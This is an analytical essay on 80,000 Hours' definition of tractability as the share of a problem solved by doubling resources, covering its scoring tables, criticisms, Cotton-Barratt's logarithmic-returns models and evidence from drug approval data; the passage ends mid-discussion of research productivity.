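# Tractability as the share of a problem solved by doubling resources: 80,000 Hours' definition

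## What the definition says and how the score is calculated

Solvability, also called tractability, measures how far extra work would go towards solving a social problem such as malaria, factory farming or the safety of artificial intelligence. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, uses it to help decide which problems to recommend. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by 80,000 Hours, defines solvability as the fraction of a problem that one would expect to solve by doubling the resources that go into it. If a problem has a solvability of 10%, doubling the money or labour should solve about a tenth of it.

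Tractability is used alongside scale, which is how much good solving the whole problem would do, and neglectedness, which is how few resources already go to the problem. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, rely heavily on these three quantities, often abbreviated ITN for importance (scale), tractability and neglectedness. Plant (2019), in *Doing Good Badly*, a philosophy thesis on the effective altruism movement's methods, describes the test as popular and even central to the movement's discussions, and adds that few people had analysed it.

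### The informal test and the change of 2017

The questions were in use before they were given numerical scores. In an early post on choosing political causes, the charity evaluator GiveWell used them as a simple checklist. Importance meant the humanitarian benefit of a small, medium or large victory. Tractability meant the prospects of winning one, given that the status quo might be too entrenched to shift. Crowdedness was the opposite of neglectedness. GiveWell Labs, a unit of GiveWell, later separated from it, became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving, according to an editor's note on Karnofsky's *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)*. 80,000 Hours credits this organisation with the first version of the framework.

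Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, still assesses tractability in words, by asking whether philanthropic money can contribute to significant progress. Its staff explain in *Strategic Cause Selection* that they now give tractability somewhat less weight than they once did, because they found it hard to judge over the medium term. A cause that looks hopeless in year two may become tractable by year five. Their example is the movement for more housing in American cities, which they funded early and which has since won major reforms in New York and California.

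In *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (13 February 2017), 80,000 Hours replaced its qualitative solvability score with the percentage of the problem that doubling resources would solve. It suggested that a doubling might cut the damage from an easy problem by 10 to 100% but solve only another 1% of a slow one. It explained that the change made the model "mathematically clean" and less dependent on assumptions, though it acknowledged that solvability was still hard to score. It particularly thanked Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at the University of Oxford.

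As Plant observes, the older version favoured problems that were larger, more solvable and more neglected, but had no rule for trading these off. Raters could not use it to choose between a bigger problem and a less crowded one. It also allowed double counting, since a rater might mark a field down once for being crowded and again for being intractable because earlier workers had already done the easy things.

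### The three ratios

The 2017 version avoids this by giving each factor a unit. Sacha Cooper's essay *Against neglectedness*, a criticism of the framework, sets the ratios out in full:

- Scale: the good done, divided by the percentage of the problem that was solved to achieve it
- Solvability: that percentage solved, divided by the percentage by which resources grew
- Neglectedness: that percentage growth in resources, divided by the number of people or dollars added

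Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentage of the problem solved, which appears in scale and solvability, and the percentage increase in resources, which appears in solvability and neglectedness. The result is the good done per extra person or dollar, which is what a prospective worker or donor wants to know.

Neglectedness is the inverse of the effort already going into a problem. One more person is a 1% increase in a field of 100 but a 0.01% increase in a field of 10,000. Solvability then converts the percentage increase in effort into a percentage of progress, and scale converts that progress into good done.

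### From percentages to points

Problems differ by factors of thousands on these measures, so 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten. These are the parts of its scoring tables that a health problem would need (a healthy life year is one year lived in full health):

| Score | Scale: healthy life years saved per year if solved | Neglectedness: direct spending per year | Neglectedness: full-time staff | Solvability: share solved by a doubling |
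|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 million | $100,000 or less | 1 or less | |
| 10 | 10 million | $1 million | 10 | |
| 8 | 1 million | $10 million | 100 | 100% |
| 6 | 100,000 | $100 million | 1,000 | 10% |
| 4 | 10,000 | $1 billion | 10,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 1,000 | $10 billion | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 100 | $100 billion | 1 million | 0.01% |

Scale scores go up to 16, which stands for a ten-percentage-point cut in the risk of human extinction. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* points out that scale spans eight factors of ten, neglectedness six and solvability only four. Solvability can therefore change the total score the least.

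Raters add the scores, which is equivalent to multiplying the underlying ratios because the scales are logarithmic. For example, a hypothetical disease might cause the loss of 1 million healthy life years a year (scale 8). If a hundred people work on it with $10 million a year (neglectedness 8), and doubling their effort would solve 10% of it (solvability 6), its total score is 22.

Calculating the impact directly, without points, gives the same answer. Adding a 101st worker increases effort by 1%. If a 100% increase solves 10% of the disease, a 1% increase solves roughly 0.1%, and 0.1% of 1 million is 1,000 healthy life years a year. 80,000 Hours also publishes a table for converting total scores back into impact. In that table, a score of 20 means that one extra person saves 100 healthy life years a year, and a score of 24 means 10,000. The scale is logarithmic, so a score of 22 means 1,000,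 and the tables are consistent. In general, the total score equals 16 plus twice the base-10 logarithm of the healthy life years that one more person would save each year.

That calculation credits the 101st worker with exactly a hundredth of what the next hundred would achieve together, which is too little if people do the most useful work first. A commenter on Cooper's essay illustrated the error with numbers. Suppose each resident of a poor village receives $2,000 in cash and gains 9 units of benefit. The gain would be 12 units at $3,000 and 14 at $4,000, and the most anyone can gain is 15. Doubling the transfer adds 5 units, a third of the 15, and an extra $1,000 is half of a doubling, so the formula gives 15 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 2.5 units, while the true gain is 3. An error of a sixth hardly matters in a system whose rows differ by factors of ten. It also disappears if solvability means the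 progress from a very small proportional increase in resources, which economists call an elasticity.

### Chances, and help that comes by accident

Handing out bednets against malaria brings steady, partial progress, while research on a malaria vaccine may achieve nothing or may remove most of the problem at once. To compare the two, 80,000 Hours scores the expected fraction of the problem solved. A 10% chance of a complete solution therefore counts the same as a certain 10% reduction (0.1 × 100% = 10%). 80,000 Hours concedes that a risk-averse person would not value the two equally, but regards the rule as a good approximation.

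The other rule is to count only direct effort, meaning money and labour that people spend with the intention of solving the problem. 80,000 Hours has normally done this since 2017, having tried to include accidental help as well and found it impractical. Ageing, for example, looks very neglected by this count because few institutes work on its causes. But 80,000 Hours thinks that most progress against ageing probably comes from biomedical research in general, which is enormous.

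The solvability score is supposed to account for accidental help that the neglectedness score leaves out. Suppose a problem receives $10 million of direct effort and accidental help worth another $90 million. Doubling the direct effort raises the total by only a tenth and might solve 1% of the problem, which gives 8 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability. A rater who counted all $100 million would give 6 for neglectedness and, if progress kept pace with spending, 6 for solvability, because doubling would add ten times as much money. The sum is 12 either way. But a rater who scores neglectedness on direct effort alone and then estimates solvability by imagining that all the effort doubles will overrate the problem tenfold.

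Direct effort also includes work that achieves nothing. Cooper's example is climate change, where some activists campaign for nuclear power and others against it. Even if the two sides cancelled each other out, the work of both would make the problem count as less neglected.

### "The problem" and "the remaining problem"

80,000 Hours words its definition in two ways. It describes doubling resources as solving a fraction of "the problem" when it introduces the three factors, but a fraction of "the remaining problem" when it explains how to score solvability. The scoring table is again based on the problem as defined under scale.

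The wordings give the same result for the first doubling of resources on a problem that is still entirely unsolved, but different results over several doublings. At 10% per doubling, ten doublings solve the whole problem on the first wording. On the second, each doubling leaves 90% of what remained before it, so ten doublings leave 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, and solve about 65%. No number of doublings solves the whole problem on this wording. Ten doublings multiply resources by 1,024, which would take the invented disease from $10 million a year to about $10 billion. Solving half the problem takes five doublings on the first wording, or $320 million a year, and between six and seven on the second, or a little under $1 billion a year.

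The choice of wording barely matters for problems with low solvability. At 1% per doubling, ten doublings solve 10% of the problem if each solves 1% of the whole, and 9.6% if each solves 1% of what remains. The choice also has little effect on a single score. If past work has already solved half of a problem, and a rater takes scale from the whole but solvability from the remainder, the result is twice what it should be, an error of 0.6 points. The ambiguity becomes serious when someone uses the solvability figure to predict what very large increases in effort would achieve, but a score for the next worker does not require that prediction.

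### Does the formula say anything?

Cooper thinks the definitions of solvability and neglectedness have fatal flaws, one of which is division by zero. If nobody works on a problem, any contribution is an infinite percentage increase in resources, so solvability becomes zero or undefined, however easy the problem is.

The algebra is right, but the case is rare and has a workaround. A commenter replied to Cooper that the framework suits additions that are small relative to existing effort, as most people's are, and that for an empty field one can ask how much of the problem a fixed sum would solve. 80,000 Hours' scoring rules also avoid zero by assuming that at least $1 million already goes to any problem unless a thorough search has shown otherwise, reasoning that even obscure problems usually attract somebody. Doubling the resources of an apparently empty field then means adding $1 million.

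Cooper also objects that the terms that cancel add nothing. One could multiply and divide by the number of dragons in Westeros, in *Game of Thrones*, and still arrive at good done per dollar. The same commenter accepted the point about algebra but denied that it mattered. Everyone wants to know the good done per dollar, but it is hard to estimate directly, and the framework rests on the claim that people find these particular factors easier to estimate and compare. Plant is less sure that the factors help, and likens the advice to telling someone who wants the volume of an object that volume is height times depth times width. That advice is useful to someone who can measure those dimensions. Budgets and disease burdens are often on record, so two of the three factors can often be measured, at least roughly. Solvability usually can't be, and 80,000 Hours itself says it is typically the hardest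 of the three to score.

Cooper also raises a stronger objection in the essay. A gift of $100 to a charity that has received $100,000 is an increase of 0.1%, while a gift of $200 to one that has received $1 million is an increase of 0.02%. The second donor gives twice as much but adds a fifth of the percentage, only because other people had already given more to that charity. Cooper concludes that the percentage cannot be a reliable guide to priority. After seeing a draft, 80,000 Hours answered that the solvability ratio is an elasticity and that a reader who recognised this would not find this a problem. Cooper replied that relabelling the ratio does not change its components.

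Both are partly right. The product of the three ratios is correct however much earlier donors gave, because a larger base lowers neglectedness and can raise solvability by the same factor. But the algebra doesn't justify treating a crowded field as a worse bet before anyone has estimated its solvability. That inference depends on the empirical claim that solvability does not rise in proportion to the resources already spent.

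Cooper also worries about problems whose value arrives all at once, such as eradicating a disease or inventing cheap fusion, where the first 90% of the work may do no good by itself. The expected-value rule addresses most of this concern. For such a problem, the "fraction solved" is best read as the added chance of complete success, so partial progress counts only to the extent that it raises that chance.

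### Where a problem begins and ends

How narrowly a rater defines a problem affects its score. 80,000 Hours warns that a well-chosen narrow problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one. For example, malaria will look more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of it, and health in Kenya will look more pressing than health in Costa Rica. 80,000 Hours sees nothing wrong with those findings, but comparing a narrow problem with a broad one can mislead, and a motivated person could exploit this.

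Suppose the invented disease is grouped with nine others that have the same burden, budget and staff, and that doubling resources would solve 10% of it but only 1% of each of the others. The group has a scale of 10 and a neglectedness of 6. A doubling spread evenly over the group solves 1.9% of the total burden, which is worth about 4.6 points. The group therefore scores 20.6, or about 190 healthy life years per extra worker, against 1,000 for the single disease. A worker who joined the group and chose the right disease would still save 1,000. A worse mistake is to combine the scale of the group with the neglectedness and solvability of the one disease. This gives a score of 24, which overstates the benefit per extra worker tenfold, so 80,000 Hours tells raters to assess scale and neglectedness for the same problem.

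Plant takes this difficulty further by asking whether anyone can rank whole problems without looking at particular ways of tackling them. Plant argues that people can discard a whole problem when they know something about every possible solution: that none would work (the example is gun control in the United States), that others will solve the problem anyway, or that it is too small to bother with. But ranking the remaining problems requires numbers, and Plant sees no source for them except the best solutions the rater knows about. On this account, "poverty is a higher priority than climate change" means that the best remedies the rater knows for poverty are more cost-effective than the best ones the rater knows for climate change. A rater who has overlooked a good remedy will rank the problem too low and then have little reason to look at it again. Plant suspects that something like this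 happened to mental health.

80,000 Hours' instructions for scoring solvability largely support Plant's point, since they tell the rater to find the best interventions and judge how much each could achieve and how likely it is to work. But the definition does not specify how the second $10 million is spent. It could be spent according to the field's present habits, good and bad, or go entirely to the best project available, and the resulting scores could differ by a row or more of the table. Plant presents all this as a modest correction to the method and does not recommend abandoning it.

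### Guessing backwards

If raters estimate solvability from particular solutions, it may just be their prior opinion about cost-effectiveness in another form. Suppose a rater knows of a programme that saves a healthy life year from the invented disease for $100. Another $10 million would save 100,000 healthy life years, which is 10% of the burden, so solvability is 6. Multiplying that 10% by scale and dividing by the budget gives one healthy life year per $100, the rater's starting figure. If the burden were ten times as large, solvability would fall to 1% and the final answer would be the same.

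80,000 Hours recommends this route where data exist. Its first rule of thumb for solvability is to look for cost-effective interventions backed by rigorous evidence. This does no harm, but the three factors then add nothing, and the charity agrees that comparing interventions directly is sensible in such cases. It built the framework for cases where direct comparison is extremely hard: political advocacy, original research, and fields with no known or well-studied interventions. It says solvability scores in these cases usually rest on judgement calls, ideally informed by a survey of experts. Circularity can cause harm here, because a rater who already believes in a field can choose a percentage that makes the total high, and readers could not detect this from the arithmetic.

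*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a draft reply to the critics from October 2025, argues that much of the criticism applies only to informal versions of the test. That may be true, but the argument doesn't apply to Plant's criticism, which was about the quantitative version. Nor does it apply to the charge of circularity, which is about where the percentage comes from and applies as much to a precise percentage as to a vague impression.

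Each score is imprecise and adding them compounds the imprecision, so 80,000 Hours advises taking the sum with "a lot of salt" and using it to compare problems, not to estimate their absolute impact. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when two totals differ by at least 4 points (a factor of 100), and treats a gap of 3 or less as closer to a tie. A rater who cannot decide between 10% and 0.1% for solvability is uncertain by 4 points on that factor alone. The charity does not believe that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, although the scores imply this if taken literally. It rejects the literal reading partly because a very high score may be an unnoticed mistake, and partly because work on seemingly unimportant problems can turn out to be useful in unforeseen ways. In its profiles of individual problems, it considers other kinds of evidence before reaching an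 overall view.

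## Mathematical models of how progress grows with resources

Extra resources may achieve less in a crowded field than in an empty one, depending on how quickly progress slows as resources grow. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of total resources brings the same amount of progress. If so, solvability does not depend on how much people have already spent, and the value of the next dollar halves each time the total doubles. The theoretical case for this pattern comes mainly from essays that Owen Cotton-Barratt began publishing in July 2014. *ITN framework*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits him with the quantitative version of the three factors.

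### A single problem of unknown difficulty

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt models problems such as building an economical fusion reactor, where nobody can estimate the resources needed even to within a factor of ten. In his model, spending less than a threshold, D, achieves nothing, and spending D solves the whole problem. He applies it only where ignorance of D is severe, which he takes to mean roughly that no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing D. This excludes problems such as giving every child a laptop, whose cost we can estimate fairly well.

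A graph of someone's beliefs about such a D, drawn on a logarithmic axis, should be wide and fairly smooth. Cotton-Barratt replaces the curve with a flat box that runs from x, the least that might be enough, to y, the most that might be necessary. This is a log-uniform distribution. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is the fraction of the box to the left of z:

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

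If x is $1 million and y is $4,096 million, which is twelve doublings away, each doubling has a one-in-twelve (8.3%) chance of solving the problem. The last doubling, from $2,048 million to $4,096 million, has the same chance as the first, from $1 million to $2 million, although it costs 2,048 times as much. Under a flat belief that meets the 30% condition, each doubling has at most a 9% chance at the outset, because a doubling covers about three-tenths of a tenfold range.

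The next doubling's chance of success rises as earlier ones fail. After $64 million without success, six of the twelve doublings remain, so the next one has a one-in-six chance. Cotton-Barratt compares this log-uniform distribution with a Pareto distribution, a power law that suits someone who has no idea even of the scale of the difficulty. Under the Pareto distribution, the chance of success from the next dollar is α/z, where α is a constant, and the next doubling always has the same chance of success, 1 − 2^(−α), however many have failed. The two distributions match the two wordings of 80,000 Hours' definition, because each doubling is worth a constant share of the whole problem under the log-uniform distribution and a constant share of what remains under the Pareto.

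Either way, the smooth curve reflects our uncertainty about a problem, and it can stop holding once we know more. If a project includes a routine task that requires 1,000 units of resources, it cannot succeed with fewer. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a COVID-19 vaccine early in the pandemic. Increasing funding from $1 million to $2 million could not noticeably raise the chance of vaccinating billions of people, but increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion could.

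### From a chance of success to the value of a dollar

A research problem usually gets solved eventually, so the benefit of extra work now is mostly that the solution arrives sooner. Cotton-Barratt built this into a second model in December 2014. He compares spending a dollar on research today with holding it for a year and spending it then. If B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, and the dollar adds a chance k/z of success this year, then spending it now is worth

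kB/z

B corresponds to scale, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability. In the flat-box model, k = p/ln(y/z), where z is the total spent so far and p is the chance of success by the time the total reaches y. Cotton-Barratt also allows a correction factor, θ, for cases where the box model fits poorly.

He had not set out to reproduce the three factors, and he counts the match as some evidence that they are robust. I think this evidence is fairly weak, because the 1/z follows directly from the assumption that beliefs are flat on a logarithmic scale.

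 It does supply something that the informal test lacked, which is a way to put a number on tractability.

Most problems have other funders, and Cotton-Barratt's version for that case needs one more step. If the solution would arrive in year n, when others will be spending R(n), an extra dollar today brings it forward by 1/R(n) of a year. He assumes that their spending grows at a steady rate and does not react to the extra dollar. Faster growth brings the solution sooner, but it also makes one dollar a smaller part of a year's spending when the solution comes. Over a long enough period these effects cancel, and the value of the dollar is approximately

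pB / (R × ln(y/z))

where R is this year's spending. His example is nuclear fusion, with rough guesses for the inputs: $5 billion of spending a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total resources reach 100 times today's. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so each extra dollar is worth 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22.

A factor of 100 is 6.64 doublings, so a 50% chance spread evenly over them is 7.5% per doubling. In general, solvability is p/log2(y/z), where p is the chance and y/z is the factor.

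This calculation doubles everything spent to date, whereas 80,000 Hours measures neglectedness by annual spending. In a field whose budget grows by 10% a year, the total to date is about eleven times this year's budget, so doubling the budget for a single year raises the total by only 9%. The two measures agree only if the budget is doubled permanently, because the total then eventually becomes twice what it would otherwise have been.

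### Elasticity, and an error of 1.44

In the talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) expressed the three ratios without assuming a particular curve. Tractability is then an elasticity, the percentage of a solution gained from 1% more work. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, point out that "1% of a solution" can mean 1% of the whole problem or a 1% increase in the progress made so far. If a campaign has delivered 1 million of the 100 million bednets that a region needs, 1% of the whole is 1 million nets and 1% more progress is 10,000. Either meaning works if scale uses the same unit. 80,000 Hours uses shares of the whole.

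If progress is logarithmic, it equals k ln W plus a constant, where W is total work. The elasticity is then k at every level of spending. Doubling W solves k ln 2, or about 0.69k, of the problem, so dividing that gain by current resources undervalues the next dollar by a factor of 1/ln 2, about 1.44. For fusion, k is 10.9% and a doubling solves 7.5%. Using 7.5% in the formula gives $15 per dollar instead of the $22 that the model implies.

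This error is about 0.3 points on 80,000 Hours' scale. It is the same for every problem with logarithmic returns, so it does not change their ranking.

### A field of many problems

If the chance of solving a single problem grows logarithmically with resources, only the expected progress is logarithmic. The problem's actual history would show no progress and then a jump. Cotton-Barratt argues that a whole field's actual record can show logarithmic returns if the field contains many separate problems. He assumes that their difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several factors of ten, that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest.

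In the simplest case, a field tackles its easiest problems first. Suppose it has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each. If each group yields roughly the same benefit, every further gain of that size requires multiplying total spending by about ten.

Researchers who knew the cost and value of every problem would instead start with the problems that have the highest ratio of benefit to cost. Cotton-Barratt argues that this order again gives roughly logarithmic returns over a central range, because the ratios also span several factors of ten. Researchers who knew neither the costs nor the values might work on all the problems at once, splitting resources equally among them. Real fields should fall between these two cases.

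He tried the know-nothing strategy in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 1.05 times as difficult as the last. If progress were logarithmic, the value of the next unit of spending would halve as total spending rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units. In the spreadsheet, it fell by a factor of only about 1.4. With 200 problems, which cover a much wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9. If researchers take the original 100 problems one at a time, easiest first, the factor is 1.98.

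The discrepancy arises because the same money is concentrated on the few remaining problems as the others get solved. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this happens much in practice, since work in a field usually raises more questions than it answers. That seems right for most sciences, though a field with a fixed list of tasks could behave like the spreadsheet. He also expects the approximation to break down near the beginning and end of a field.

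### Other curves

Logarithmic returns are one case of a more general model. Suppose that funders take the best opportunities first, and that the money they could spend at cost-effectiveness q or higher is proportional to q^(−α). This is again a Pareto distribution, but of opportunities rather than beliefs about one threshold. After total spending E, the cost-effectiveness of the next dollar is proportional to E^(−η), where η = 1/α. Economists call this curve isoelastic. Returns are logarithmic when η is 1, as they approximately are in Cotton-Barratt's field of equally valuable problems.

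A higher α means that mediocre opportunities are plentiful compared with excellent ones, so returns fall more slowly. The exponent makes a large difference to how heavily a rater should penalise a crowded field:

| Curve | Value of the next dollar after a tenfold rise in spending | Elasticity after the same rise |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (η = 0) | unchanged | 10 times higher |
| η = 0.375 | 2.4 times lower | 4.2 times higher |
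| Logarithmic (η = 1) | 10 times lower | unchanged |
| η = 1.5 | 32 times lower | 3.2 times lower |

Coefficient Giving used the exponent of 0.375 in 2021 to model the returns to GiveWell's spending. A rater who assumed logarithmic returns for that spending would overstate the penalty for a tenfold larger budget by a factor of four.

MacAskill and colleagues note that when returns are linear, tractability rises in proportion to the work already done, even though the problem has become no easier. They suggest replacing neglectedness with "leverage", the progress made by the next unit of work divided by the average progress per unit over the whole problem. Leverage is 1 throughout a linear problem, and it starts high and falls when returns diminish. Calculating it requires an estimate of the total work needed to solve the problem, which people don't have for fusion.

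### How much can solvability vary?

If the flat-box model is right, raters who badly misjudge how much work remains will make a much smaller error about solvability. For example, if a problem has a 50% chance of eventual success and reaching that chance requires ten times the resources spent so far, each doubling solves 15% of the problem in expectation. If it requires a million times the resources, each doubling solves 2.5%. A 100,000-fold difference in the resource estimate therefore changes the result by a factor of six. Cotton-Barratt concluded in 2014 that this part of tractability rarely changes the final answer by more than about a factor of ten.

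The logarithm does not reduce the effect of changes in p, so lowering the chance of eventual success from 50% to 0.5% cuts solvability a hundredfold. A perpetual motion machine has low solvability for this reason. Travel to other stars may be possible, but present spending is far below the range where success is plausible, and Cotton-Barratt would use θ to lower its solvability.

Thomas Kwa turned the idea into a rule of thumb in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. Kwa starts from a baseline in which one doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving the problem. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory would do better than that, such as starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis. A problem ten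 times more tractable than the baseline would be completely solved by one doubling, and such opportunities are rare. That leaves a range from 1% to 100% per doubling.

The upper limit follows almost entirely from arithmetic, while the lower one depends on a judgement about what 1,000 times the resources could do. Kwa allows exceptions for problems with linear returns (such as clearing a pile of rubbish from a yard), problems that may be impossible, and problems that nobody knows how to attack. Teleportation may be an example of both of the last two. Commenters tested the lower limit by imagining a school student who has spent 100 hours failing to solve a mathematics problem. One thought that another 100 hours would probably give the student more than a 1% chance of solving it, since the student might find a trick. Another thought a lower figure was reasonable if the student had already tried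 every available tool. They did not agree on which kind of student real research resembles.

In practice, the rule can also make a problem look better merely because someone has defined it more broadly. *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), an essay by the forum writer Lizka on rough calculations with the three factors, accepts Kwa's core argument but shows how to abuse it. For example, a project to vaccinate 100 people could be redefined to include 100,000 unvaccinated people in a war zone whom nobody can reach. Scale then rises about a thousandfold, tractability falls by about as much, and neglectedness hardly changes. But a rater who assumes that tractability can fall by at most a factor of 100 would rate the project about ten times better, even though the extra money would go to the same 100 people.

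Lizka's remedy is to restrict the problem to the part that current methods could solve and lower the scale score to match. The hundredfold range is a reasonable check on an extreme score when a problem is well defined and has a known approach, but it doesn't replace asking what the next doubling of resources would pay for.

### Harder problems and larger budgets

A problem with a low solvability score may need more effort from the world, as people sometimes object, and still be a worse choice for one additional person. Suppose two risks are equally harmful and nobody yet works on either. Each worker removes 1% of the first risk, so 100 workers eliminate it. Each worker removes 0.1% of the second, so eliminating it takes 1,000. If the harm is great enough to justify the cost, society should assign ten times as many people to the second risk, but a single volunteer would achieve ten times as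 much by working on the first.

Cotton-Barratt distinguishes an area's absolute priority, which is how much the world should spend on it in total, from its marginal priority, which is how valuable additional spending is now. He uses this distinction to explain why climate change could deserve a very large share of the world's resources and still be a poor choice for one more person, because it already receives so much attention. He makes an exception for people with a much better approach than the usual ones.

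Logarithmic returns alone do not produce this reversal. In Cotton-Barratt's model with a single funder, the best total investment is kB/i, where i is the interest rate, so if the benefits are equal, the less tractable problem should get less money, both in total and from the next donor. The reversal occurs only if more money eventually stops helping with the easier problem. The flat-box model allows for that because its box has an upper end, but a solvability score doesn't show where that end is.

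### Problems that pay only at the end

Cooper also argues, in *Against neglectedness*, that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant to problems whose value arrives all at once. If a breakthrough takes a fixed amount of work, all of that work is necessary, and the last hour is worth no more than the first. Starting early then has no special advantage, and there is no reason to rate a field lower because many people already work on it.

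This is correct when people know how much work the breakthrough needs. When they do not, the threshold model gives diminishing expected returns, even though the value arrives all at once. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) applies this to a group deciding whether to join an effort. If the rest of the world will spend $64 million on the earlier problem, which could cost anything from $1 million to $4,096 million, a group that adds another $64 million raises the chance of success by 8.3 percentage points. Had the group assumed that the problem would cost $100 million, it would have expected its contribution to raise the chance of success from 0 to 100%.

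Cotton-Barratt replied to finm that a single estimate can also mislead in the other direction. If the group had assumed a cost of $200 million, it would have concluded that its money was useless, even though the chance was still 8.3 points. He added that extra work usually changes when a problem gets solved, not whether it does, unless it must be solved by a certain time.

Estimating the three factors separately can also mislead when they are uncertain. finm imagines a box that contains one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $1,000 but has less than a 0.1% chance of being solved within an hour. The other pays $1 and is almost certain to be solved. An hour's work is worth less than $1 on average, because the large prize comes only with the almost impossible puzzle. Multiplying the average prize, about $500, by the average chance of success, about a half, gives $250 instead. Someone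 who believes that a problem is either important or tractable, but probably not both, will make the same mistake if they multiply its average scale by its average solvability.

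## What the record of real fields shows

If the models are right, a field with many separate problems should make about equal progress each time its total resources double. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared this prediction with data on drug approvals, quality of life, the history of research and experience curves, which track how a product's cost falls as its makers gain experience. He concluded that the data support it. He treats the pattern as a first approximation and says he uses it when he wants a fast answer or does not know how far a field has come.

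Drug approvals are the easiest of these to check, because people have counted both the money and the output for decades.

### Sixty years of new drugs

For each billion dollars that industry spent on research, adjusted for inflation, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved about a hundredth as many new drugs in 2010 as in 1950, according to Jack Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. He and his colleagues had named the trend in 2012 by spelling "Moore" backwards, because it is the reverse of Moore's law, which describes the exponential improvement of computer chips. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* quotes their paper as saying that the number of approvals per billion dollars halved roughly every nine years. The two figures agree, because sixty years contain 6.7 such halvings and 2^6.7 is about 100.

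The number of approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, so spending must have doubled about every nine years. When annual spending grows at a steady rate for long enough, the total spent to date doubles just as often. If the FDA approves 25 drugs a year, patients gain 225 drugs each time the total doubles, and each set of 225 costs twice as much as the last. The number of drugs therefore grows logarithmically with total spending.

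The period is long enough to exclude some other curves, provided that nothing except spending changed. If spending rises a hundredfold from a starting point of 25 approvals a year, the isoelastic curves described earlier predict very different results:

| Curve | Fall in approvals per dollar | Approvals a year at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (η = 0) | none | 2,500 |
| η = 0.375 | 5.6-fold | about 440 |
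| Logarithmic (η = 1) | 100-fold | 25 |
| η = 1.5 | 1,000-fold | 2 or 3 |

Even if approvals had risen from 20 to 30 a year, or fallen from 30 to 20, the exponent would be between about 0.9 and 1.1.

But much else did change. Spending grew almost exponentially, so the running total of anything that happens at a constant annual rate will look logarithmic when plotted against spending. If companies would have produced 25 drugs a year on half the money, the graph would have the same shape and the extra spending would have bought nothing. This is plausible, because Decoding Bio's *a conversation with jack scannell* lists a habit of throwing money at problems among the causes of the decline. Past returns had been good and large budgets signalled status, so costs rose without a matching rise in approvals.

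Regulators also tightened their requirements after 1962, which made each approval more expensive, while DNA sequencing, chemical screening and other research tools became far cheaper. These changes have opposite effects, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Isolating the effect of money would require cases where budgets changed for reasons unrelated to the state of the science.

Scannell's explanation of the decline resembles Cotton-Barratt's model of a field that solves its easiest problems first. Companies discovered nearly all of today's antibiotics before 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s. Once the patents expired, generic copies appeared, often at about a tenth of the original price, and generics now make up over 90% of US prescriptions. A new drug for the same illness has to beat a good, cheap old one. Companies have therefore moved towards diseases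 such as advanced Alzheimer's, where laboratory and animal tests poorly predict what will work in patients.

But Scannell thinks a test that predicts patients' responses well is generally worth more than being able to screen tens or even hundreds of times as many candidates. He does not think researchers are running out of compounds or biological targets to try. Companies underinvest in such tests because competitors can use the knowledge for free, whereas a patent protects a new compound. The record shows what doubling the budget achieved under those incentives. A funder who spent the next doubling on better tests might do considerably better, so the record does not establish how solvable the problem is for that funder.

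### Approvals and health

*biotech questions* (2024) points out that a count of new drugs misses new uses for old ones. Humira, a drug for autoimmune diseases, has FDA approval for nine conditions but counts only once. New drugs also vary enormously in value. Most offer marginal gains, while the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 let billions of people return to normal life. Cotton-Barratt's argument for a smooth curve excludes fields where one discovery is worth far more than the rest. Medicine may therefore fit his model when output is measured in approvals but not when it is measured in health.

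The trend in drug approvals broke in about 2010, and since then annual approvals have roughly doubled and approvals per dollar have risen modestly. Scannell attributes this partly to genetic methods that help researchers find good tests for rare diseases with simple genetic causes. Each new drug now has fewer eligible patients, so health benefits have probably grown less than the number of approvals. A change of method altered how many drugs a doubling of resources produces, and a curve fitted to the years before 2010 could not have predicted that.

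A solvability score is a percentage of a problem, so converting 225 drugs into a score would also require deciding how many drugs would amount to a complete solution. These data are evidence about whether solvability stays constant as a field grows, but not about whether it is 1% or 10%.

### Falling research productivity and the choice of unit

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb looked for the same decline across several fields. They define research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers. According to a summary of an early draft of their study in The Incidental Economist's *Are scientific advances getting harder to achieve?*, doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 25 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density still doubled about every two years because the industry kept adding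 researchers.

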